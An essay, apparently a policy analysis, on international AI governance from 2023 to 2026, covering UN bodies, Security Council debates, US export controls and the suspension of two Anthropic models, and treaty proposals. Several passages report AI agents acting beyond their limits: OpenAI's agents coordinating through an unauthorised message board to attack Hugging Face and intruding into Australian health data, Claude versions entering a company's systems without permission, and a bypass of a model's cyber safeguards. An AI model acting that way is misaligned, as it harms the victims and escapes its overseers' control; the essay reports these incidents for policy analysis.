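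Governments on both sides appealed to sovereignty. The American delegate objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind" and said that the UN was exceeding its mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the developing countries of the Group of 77 had stressed sovereignty when they supported the resolution in August. The United States wanted freedom from outside rules, while the Group of 77 wanted a say in rules that others would otherwise make. These positions roughly match Krasner's Westphalian sovereignty and international legal sovereignty. The Panel affects the second much more than the first because it cannot impose anything.

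Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who its delegate said had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank. The United Kingdom voted for the list but urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements. In July 2026 Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the Panel's first report did not establish its independence.

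Resolution 79/325 protects the Panel's reports from governments fairly well. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, but the resolution gives them no such power over the AI Panel's reports. They have more influence over who writes the reports, since the Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to the people they nominate. CSIS found that many Western governments wanted independent experts chosen on merit, whereas many developing countries thought states should shape the Panel. The compromise relies heavily on each member's conduct, so the British request for published procedures seems sensible.

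### The first Dialogue and the first report

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states with companies and campaigners. All 193 were entitled to attend, but by Stokel-Walker's count 30 sent no delegation.

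The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with computing power, training and public services. Most other groups put safety first. The conference held a session on each of four themes, including the gap between rich and poor countries and human oversight of AI. In his opening speech, Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. The United States sent an adviser, who spoke mainly about growth and wider use of AI.

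People who met at a forum later in July to discuss the conference were mildly positive about it, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several thought it had given developing countries their first real chance to influence how the world governs AI. Others found the discussion abstract and could not see what would come next.

The Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, presented its first report at the Dialogue. According to the report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The report also found that the size of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. METR's November estimate of this growth was already slightly faster,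 and a yearly survey of existing research will often be out of date in this way.

According to the report, governments need scientific evidence to make good rules, but clear evidence may arrive too late to act on. The co-chairs still declined to recommend any policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. This was probably wise for a new body whose mandate the United States already rejects. But somebody else has to turn the findings into rules, and the Dialogue cannot do that either.

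The Panel's brief on AI agents was more timely. The Center on International Cooperation reports that it appeared in September, as the General Assembly opened, and dealt with the July attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

The public record on this incident is unusually good. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. If the victim had been less open, the Panel would have had much less information. It had no way to learn about the intrusion into Australia's health statistics during the month when OpenAI knew of it and the Australian government did not.

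### The Security Council's first debates

British Foreign Secretary James Cleverly chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. China's delegate warned against letting the technology become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Guterres supported a new UN body for AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments should not leave AI to companies and needed reliable ways to test it. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wanted the UN to have a central role.

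The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. South Korea held an open debate on 24 September 2025, the day before the launch of the Global Dialogue. Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Bengio wanted substantial government oversight of developers and far more research on trustworthy AI. Yejin Choi, a Stanford University computer scientist, wanted researchers to develop smaller systems that learn from less data, so that more countries could build their own. These requests appear in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

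Poland's president told the same meeting that the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict. The Council adopted none. Countries have not agreed on the treaty on autonomous weapons either, and a push by about 100 of them to start negotiating one failed in November 2026.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France used its presidency of the Council in September 2026 to call the first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It had to explain why the Council should address these risks, and relied partly on the familiar argument that AI spreads dangerous expertise.

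Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot gave a second reason in an October essay, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He pointed to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission. In both cases, the models were supposed to have no internet access. Barrot argued that models that act outside their designers' limits are a threat serious enough for the Council to take up, and that governments had probably not heard about every incident.

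The second reason is newer and harder to fit into the Charter. The victims were companies, nobody died, and no state had attacked another. France was really asking the Council to consider what similar systems might do when they are more capable. Article 39 gives the Council enough discretion to accept that argument, but the Council has not yet said when an AI system would count as a threat to the peace. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, written before the meeting, listed this omission among the gaps in the Council's approach.

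Four people briefed the Council. Most of their requests appear in an account by China's state news agency, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- *Yoshua Bengio* called for an agreed definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also wanted governments to license frontier AI, as Stanciuc reports, and rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down.
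- *Sam Altman*, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments, engineers and operators of critical infrastructure to warn one another about weaknesses.
- *Dario Amodei*, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common tests for misuse and loss of control, a way for states to verify one another's commitments, and notification of incidents that matter for global security.
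- *Clément Delangue*, the chief executive of Hugging Face, suggested making companies share the full records of what their agents did. He wanted more open-source AI, so that a few companies or countries would not hold all the power.

Some of these proposals serve the interests of the people who made them. Hugging Face's business depends on openly available models, and OpenAI and Anthropic could afford expensive tests more easily than smaller rivals. That is a reason for caution about the details, but not about the one point all four agreed on. They all said the world needs to hear about AI incidents sooner and in more detail, and Altman and Amodei were asking for a duty that would fall on their own companies.

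Amodei's request for verification addresses the Charter's main weakness in governing AI. Verification would also require Anthropic to let outsiders report more than the company let METR publish in October.

Barrot asked governments to write common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI, as Shang and Tan (2026) report for Xinhua. The United States, China and Russia did not agree on whether such a mechanism should exist, and the meeting ended without a resolution.

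### November 2026

Guterres became more specific over the autumn. On 16 September he said that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

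Participants at the summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropists jointly fund regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports.

The next day Guterres took his proposal to the Security Council's open debate on conflict resolution and new technology. He called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and accountability for the companies. He said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising international peace, and that the countries with the most capable AI had the greatest responsibility. These details come from Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation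 to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, five weeks after the debate, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet his timetable. A year is also very little time for diplomacy on this scale, although AI can change a great deal in that time.

No binding text had followed from any of these meetings by early December 2026. Even non-binding wording is hard to agree on. According to Global Issues, Council members had tense talks over the language on new technology in their September statement on terrorism. The most concrete change was an informal group of Council experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November (Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026)). The group could give the Council the regular technical advice it lacked, but it has no powers. *Aware but Unwired* had predicted something like this, since a formal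 new body would need more agreement among the permanent members than there is.

### How the new bodies score on the six tasks

| Task | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what developers are building | Partly: summarises research, but cannot demand company data | A little: governments and companies exchange experience | A little: hears from developers it invites |
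| Agreeing limits | No: may not prescribe policy | Perhaps non-binding priorities in 2027 | Could do so by resolution, but has not |
| Verifying compliance | No | No | Has no inspectors for AI |
| Enforcing | No | No | Has the power, subject to the veto |
| Sharing benefits | Reports on who is missing out | Discusses it at length, but has no fund | No |
| Acting fast enough | Published a brief about two months after the Hugging Face incident | Meets two days a year | Met about ten weeks after the Hugging Face incident |

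The new bodies help most with the first task, though they depend on what companies choose to reveal. They do nothing for verification, partly because the advisory body deliberately left the hard functions for later. But governments that start with the easy tasks may run out of time for the difficult ones.

The middle column also shows a drawback of including everyone. When governments had to rank their priorities for the Dialogue, they chose capacity-building over safety, which is reasonable for a country that has no AI industry to regulate. A universal forum will therefore tend to spend its time on sharing benefits. Capacity-building and safety could support each other if access to computing power came with safety conditions, as Ho and colleagues suggested, but the UN has no computing power to offer.

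### What a universal forum is worth

The case for the UN's work on AI starts with the 118 countries that, as of 2024, had joined none of the main AI initiatives outside the UN. Those countries will live with the effects of AI built elsewhere, and the UN gives them a place to speak about those effects, which they clearly want to do. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022.

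Nighat Dad, a Pakistani lawyer who has advised the UN on AI, accepts that a few companies and the governments that host them hold the power to slow AI down. In Stokel-Walker's article she argues that the UN can stop the rest of the world from becoming merely "the track that the AI race is run on". The record supports this modest claim. The United States objected to the Panel but could not veto the Assembly's appointment of it, and the scientists went to work.

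A shared evidence base is useful because most governments cannot test a frontier model. Without the Panel, they would have to rely on the developers, on American or Chinese officials, or on the press. The Panel's figures could also help rivals negotiate, because neither side would have to accept the other's numbers. But the Panel is only valuable if people trust it, and the United States voted against it, though American companies are the ones it most needs to study.

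*Aware but Unwired* makes a more ambitious argument for the Security Council's debates. It suggests that when governments keep repeating ideas such as "meaningful human control", they contribute to customary law and make other positions harder to defend. This may be true in the long run, but speeches will do little while armies give algorithms a larger role in choosing targets.

The most common criticism is that the UN is slow. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* argues that many of its procedures date from the age of the telegram. The Panel's history supports this criticism. The advisory body recommended a panel in September 2024, and the first report came 22 months later. Governments took about 17 of those months to agree on the terms and appoint the members, and the scientists then produced the report in less than five. Future reports should come more quickly now that the Panel exists,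 but a new body with stronger powers would have to go through the same slow negotiations and appointments.

Changing the existing bodies will take time too. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure the Panel and the Dialogue, told Stokel-Walker that recent events were unlikely to change anything material at the UN in the short run. The resolution does not provide for a review until the Assembly's 82nd session, from September 2027 to September 2028. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting before then.

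Oweke also pointed out that any member can propose a new resolution at any time. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two without a vote, an American resolution on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on capacity-building in July. So the review date does not prevent governments from acting sooner. The more serious limit is that an Assembly resolution cannot bind a developer or the state that hosts it. CSIS concluded in 2025 that American opposition had greatly reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, and the vote on the Panel has strengthened that case.

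Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thinks the UN should concentrate on what national governments, regions and companies cannot do for themselves. Her example is detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them, which all four of the Council's briefers also wanted. A reporting system would not require governments to agree on limits first, and it could start with the definitions Bengio asked for. The Panel could analyse the reports for countries without their own experts. But a company would still have to file the reports, and only a government with authority over the company can make it do so, which for the leading developers means the United States or China.

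## 2022 to 2026: states that keep control of AI for themselves

Governments with authority over AI developers have used that authority mostly to decide who gets the technology. Between 2022 and 2026 the United States limited who could buy advanced chips and, for nearly three weeks, who could use two American models. China drafted its own controls, and dozens of other countries paid for AI they hoped no foreign government could take away. This is the Westphalian model in practice, because each state decides what may leave its territory, and a state that others refuse to supply has to develop the technology itself.

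### Controls on chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on computing speed and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. The data limit matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. The department also restricted the tools for making such chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them. The rules also applied to many foreign companies, because the United States claims authority over chips that foreigners make with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands, home to some of the few firms that make the tools, added their own controls in 2023.

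The American chip designer Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers chips that were nearly as fast as its best ones but exchanged data just slowly enough to comply with US export controls. The Commerce Department closed this loophole in October 2023. This took a year, but the US government could do it without anyone else's consent, which is the main practical advantage of national control.

*Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) recounts how the controls then spread well beyond China, culminating in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, could buy American chips more or less freely. Most of the world faced a cap on the number of chips, and about 25 adversaries could buy practically none. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025,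 days before companies had to comply. That same week, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced large chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whose purchases the rule would have capped.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip far above the 2022 limits, to approved Chinese buyers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. A government that sets export limits alone can also relax them or sell exemptions. Any country that had come to rely on the 2022 limits for its own safety would have had no say in the decision.

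### The rise of sovereign AI

Frazier calls a country's AI sovereignty strong if it gets all its data, computing power, talent and energy at home, and weak if it lets trusted allies supply some of them. Until recently, most governments accepted weak sovereignty and relied on Nvidia's chips or Chinese open models. By 2026, some 46 countries were putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*.

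Some reasons are unrelated to rivalry. Models learn mostly from English text and work markedly worse in Arabic, Thai or Punjabi, so a government may want a model that serves its own citizens well. Other reasons concern security. Canada, for example, grew wary of buying American fighter jets because American companies would have to maintain them.

Frazier objects that the strong kind of sovereignty could cause what it is meant to prevent. Governments that see AI as a strategic asset will direct money towards military uses and keep research secret. Their neighbours will notice and do the same, which is Herz's security dilemma applied to computing. The argument is plausible for the United States and China but weaker for a country like Thailand, where a national language model is unlikely to alarm other governments.

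### The access directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defending software against attack. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it was switching both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

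The government's letter did not explain its concern in any detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on weaker models and reported that several, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the directive denied British and Japanese users capabilities they could have got from a Chinese model.

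On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had added a filter that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, prompt reports of misuse, and computing power for official tests. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

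The episode shows how quickly a national government can act. The government learned of a possible danger and had the model out of use that evening, whereas the Security Council took about ten weeks to hold a meeting after the attack on Hugging Face. The government was faster partly because it skipped any public test of the evidence. It also learned more about what one developer was building, but nobody outside the United States did. Anthropic agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process. Its complaint would also apply to any international body that gained this power.

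### How other states reacted

America's closest intelligence partners, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, reportedly also lost access. So did the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty*. The institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, so the directive seems to have shut out some of the people best able to judge whether the danger was real.

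European officials first asked for equal treatment. A European Commission spokesman said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Euronews, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, described Europe as "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, rejects the idea that the United States had used a "kill switch" on Europe, but objects that the directive applied according to nationality rather than threat, so it covered a French hospital but not an American cybercriminal.

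*The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects reactions from politicians in several countries. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that if others control a country's infrastructure, they can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. Leading figures in Canada and the Netherlands also called for more control over AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the kill switch on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*.

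Much less changed in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* found that India's plans for its own AI were still only proposals. On 3 June, nine days before the directive, the European Union had published a plan to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The plan calls for about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard. The clearest changes were in intelligence work. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it was replacing the American company Palantir with a French one, and Germany's also changed supplier, as the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports. These contracts are for data analysis, for which European firms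 already had products.

Kerry, who was acting US secretary of commerce in 2013, expects the resentment to last. That year Edward Snowden's leaks revealed American surveillance of foreigners' communications. The Obama administration reformed its practices, but European courts later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Those courts were applying European privacy law, however, and no comparable law gives Europeans a claim to an American AI model.

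### What sovereignty does for a dependent state

In June 2026 the United States gave an order to a company on its own soil, which is an ordinary use of domestic sovereignty. No American official entered a European data centre or told a European government what to do. The states that lost access kept their sovereignty in all four of Krasner's senses, because none of those senses includes a right to be supplied.

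The position under international law is much the same. The principle of non-intervention forbids coercion, and Washington had demanded nothing from its allies. Even a hostile embargo may be lawful. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not consider the American trade embargo a breach of non-intervention. Trade law adds few limits. Weymouth notes that export controls mostly fall outside World Trade Organization rules or within their national security exceptions.

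A dependent state therefore needs more than legal independence. It could try to build its own frontier models, but few states can, since the United States and China hold about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power. The European Union's only frontier developer is France's Mistral, whose models lag behind the American ones. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Nolan that Europe would do better to develop smaller, more efficient models. If they are only a few percentage points worse, she argues, an all-out race may not be worth it. This sounds right for hospitals and tax offices, but a small difference could matter much more in cyber defence, where an attacker may have the better model.

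Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*. A European data centre alone would not have helped in June, because the US directive covered foreign nationals wherever they were. Anthropic would have to leave American jurisdiction altogether, and Washington could treat moving its model weights abroad as an export that needed a licence.

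Open-weight models give dependent states better protection against a cut-off, because no foreign government can delete a copy that a state runs on its own machines. These models are hard to control for the same reason: nobody can recall them. But a copy does not improve by itself, and the best open-weight models come from China, whose government could restrict later versions.

States can also bargain. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs, so the Netherlands could withhold them in return. This is the self-help of the Westphalian model, and it works for the few countries in such a position. Kerry points out that neither the United States nor China can develop AI entirely alone. A country with no chips, minerals, cheap energy or large market has little to bargain with.

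The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) calls for Europe to control its dependencies. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026) concludes that many governments may be choosing between kinds of "managed dependence" rather than between dependence and full sovereignty. For those governments, a promise of continued access, with notice and reasons before any suspension, might be worth more than a national model. They could get such a promise only by agreement with the supplier's government.

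### What the governments want

The United States holds that international bodies should not govern AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said so at the Security Council in September 2025 and again at the AI summit in New Delhi the following February. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He argued that bureaucracies and central control would hold back a technology that could bring great prosperity. In his view, rules made in the name of safety protect established companies, shut developing countries out of the AI economy and increase the danger of tyranny. President Trump again rejected global governance in September 2026.

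The US administration objects to international institutions more than to cooperation itself. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, who called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" in June 2026. He said it was still considering working with other countries on cybersecurity, attacks on infrastructure and deepfakes. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration also gave a strategic reason for its skepticism, saying that Chinese companies have tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

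Kratsios's warning about central control has some merit, since a world regulator could abuse its power or protect the largest companies. But the June directive was also central control. One government issued it, it took effect at once, and the hundreds of millions of people using the model had no way to object. Four months earlier, in New Delhi, Kratsios had offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". The directive gave them good reason to pursue it, though perhaps with other suppliers.

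China says that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for equal rights for all countries, more influence for developing ones, and respect for national sovereignty. It opposes exclusive groups and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China may be sincere, but its position also suits its interests, because a forum where every state has a vote is a good place to oppose American chip controls. Neither the initiative nor the proposal includes a right for inspectors to enter Chinese laboratories.

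China has also used export controls for years, at first mainly on raw materials. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. As drafted, the controls would not do what the United States did in June, because foreigners could keep using Chinese models online. China could change the draft, however, and a company's access to foreign customers would still depend on Beijing's goodwill.

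Russia insists that AI rules are a national matter. At the Security Council's 2023 meeting on AI, it questioned whether the Council should discuss the subject. It made a similar argument about the whole Pact for the Future when it tried to add a clause on domestic jurisdiction. President Putin complained in 2023 that Western models ignored Russian culture, and called a foreign monopoly over such systems unacceptable. Russia has no developer near the frontier and sanctions restrict its supply of chips, so it would have little influence over common technical standards. Its veto protects it from anything the Council might impose.

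Pakistan and other developing countries have a different worry, that "pacing" AI could become gatekeeping. Pacing means slowing the most advanced development so that safety measures can keep up. A country still trying to enter the field may suspect that those ahead will write the limits to keep it out. India has made the same complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades.

Whether developing countries are right to be suspicious of limits on AI depends on whom the limits bind. A cap on the largest training runs would bind American and Chinese companies first and give everyone else time to catch up. But a cap on how many chips a country may import, like those in the Diffusion Rule, binds countries that are already behind. The June directive made permission to use a finished model depend on nationality. Developing countries have seen more limits on newcomers than on leaders, so their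 suspicion is reasonable. It justifies looking closely at any proposed limit, but not rejecting pacing itself, because a country without an AI industry could still suffer from a disaster that a slower pace would have prevented.

### Rival technology blocs

Weymouth's essay in *International Organization* argues that "techno-blocs" are replacing multilateral cooperation. A techno-bloc is a selective alliance that, unlike a military one, includes companies as partners alongside governments. Its members coordinate control over chips, computing power or models and exclude others. Weymouth attributes the blocs to the power of these companies, which the essay calls "digital warlords" because they control what everyone else needs. Nvidia supplies 92% of the specialised processors in data centres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC accounts for 65% of the output of factories that make chips for other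 companies. Trade institutions discipline states but have few means of dealing with firms, so governments seek control outside those institutions.

The evidence comes from three main cases:

- *The United States* coordinated its chip controls with Japan and the Netherlands. In 2025 it agreed to supply leading Nvidia chips to the Emirates, which adopted American security standards and offered money and cheap energy. American companies and a Saudi-backed firm announced $80 billion of joint projects, $20 billion of it for data centres in the United States.
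- *China* sells cloud services, surveillance systems and networks as a package with its infrastructure projects. One study found 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 partner countries. In Islamabad, Huawei built facial recognition and tracking into the local security system.
- *The European Union* has few leading AI companies, so it uses its market. Its AI Act applies to anyone who offers AI systems to users in the EU, wherever the company is.

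These cases show that selective deals are common, but not that the deals caused multilateral cooperation to decline. Weymouth interprets the cases without a statistical comparison. Governments also created the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue in the year the essay came out. The new bodies are weak, but the blocs had no strong multilateral system for AI to replace.

The explanation is less convincing than the description. The 2022 controls targeted China's military and technological progress, not Nvidia's power, and Nvidia lost sales because of them. Rivalry between states explains them better. The June directive also fits poorly with the comparison to warlords. Weymouth writes that governments can't fully control these firms, yet Anthropic withdrew its best product within hours of receiving a letter.

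The same event suggests that blocs give their weaker members little protection. The United States leads Pax Silica, an alliance for secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs, whose members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Israel and, since February 2026, India. The directive exempted none of them. Membership may help a country get chips, but it did not give any member a right to use a model.

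The blocs are also less separate than those of the Cold War. An Emirati fund is helping to pay for French data centres that France presents as an alternative to American and Chinese AI, and Germany is building a "sovereign" system for public services using OpenAI's models, hosted in a German company's cloud. Overlaps like these leave some room for wider agreements. They also mean that German civil servants could lose access to that system if the United States restricted OpenAI as it restricted Anthropic.

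### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. The promise was narrow and had no verification, but each side could cite the other's account.

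After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump's government rejected global governance and accepted talks with its main rival in the same month. The two positions are consistent if it objects to being outvoted, which cannot happen in talks between two countries.

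Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but did not say what these would be. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found that no written statement released after the talks included this.

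Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 promise, since armies use AI for many decisions that do not involve nuclear weapons. But a spoken account from one side leaves the important terms undefined. A human might "take part" by choosing each target or by approving a list of a thousand. Without a text, neither government could show that the other had broken the agreement, and a later president could deny that it existed.

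The incident channel could be more useful, and it has a good precedent. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. An AI channel would need a similar written duty, along with the agreed definition of an incident that Bengio asked for. It would also need companies to report incidents promptly, because governments can't warn each other about incidents they don't know about.

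### Two powers or 193

The case for leaving the hardest questions to the United States and China is that they already have authority over most of the chips and developers that an agreement would need to control. A limit they agreed to place on the largest training runs would cover most of the danger from frontier AI as soon as it took effect, while the votes of the other 191 states could not make up for a disagreement between them. Two governments can also share secrets about verification that they would never disclose in a meeting of all 193 UN member states.

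Arms control offers some support. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then negotiated better terms, strengthening the right to peaceful nuclear technology and adding a duty to negotiate disarmament. The disarmament promise has been the least effective part of the treaty.

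The argument against a deal between two powers is that they will address only their own concerns. They might agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons but leave out AI agents that break into other countries' computers. They might also agree to keep the best models and chips for themselves, which would reduce the number of dangerous actors but confirm Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping. People elsewhere would bear much of the risk without having voted for either government. The deal would also become less effective as capabilities became cheap enough for others, because it would not bind developers in other countries or the states that host them.

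The argument for starting with the United States and China is the stronger one on limits to frontier development, because no wider agreement could work without them. It is much weaker for incidents and access, where third countries hold part of the evidence and suffer part of the harm. Officials running a channel between Washington and Beijing, for example, would have had no reason to tell Canberra about the break-in by OpenAI's agent.

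## 2023 to 2026: proposals for other kinds of AI institution

An agreement between the United States and China would leave out nearly every other country, while the UN bodies that include all countries have no power over either. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have designed institutions that might avoid both problems. The table starts with the designs closest to the Westphalian and Charter models, in which states join by choice and deal with one another as equals.

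| Proposal | Members | Voting | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the atomic one | Any state that joins | Board of states, no veto | Inspectors and monitored data centres | Members cut off chips or refer the case to the Security Council |
| Certification of countries | Any state whose AI rules meet the standard | Left open | Audits of national regulators | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |
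| Framework convention | Any state | Usually consensus | Left to later protocols | Left to later protocols |
| Consortium like Intelsat | The United States and eight allies, then investors | By investment, with 52% for the United States | Oversight of large training runs | Loss of AI trade, shutdown switches |
| Convention at a threshold | States that pause development | The United States has the last word | Proof that a state has paused | For the convention to decide |
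| Single world project | States that give up their own projects | For the treaty to decide | Checks for rival projects | A ban on all other frontier AI |
| Revised UN Charter | All UN members | Could replace the veto | Could add inspectors | Chapter VII, perhaps amended |

### An atomic agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI projects. The new agency would cover any project above a set level of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits. Its board could copy the IAEA's, which guarantees seats to the ten countries most advanced in atomic technology (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023).

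Some campaigners want a treaty that would stop frontier development as well as inspect it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed requiring states to regulate AI above one limit on computing power and forbid it above a higher one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, suggested figures for such limits in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Its plan would require monitoring of training runs of more than 10²² operations, or steps of arithmetic, and ban any above 10²⁴. Members would move their AI chips into declared data centres, where monitors could check what the chips were doing. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as many operations as MIRI's plan would allow.

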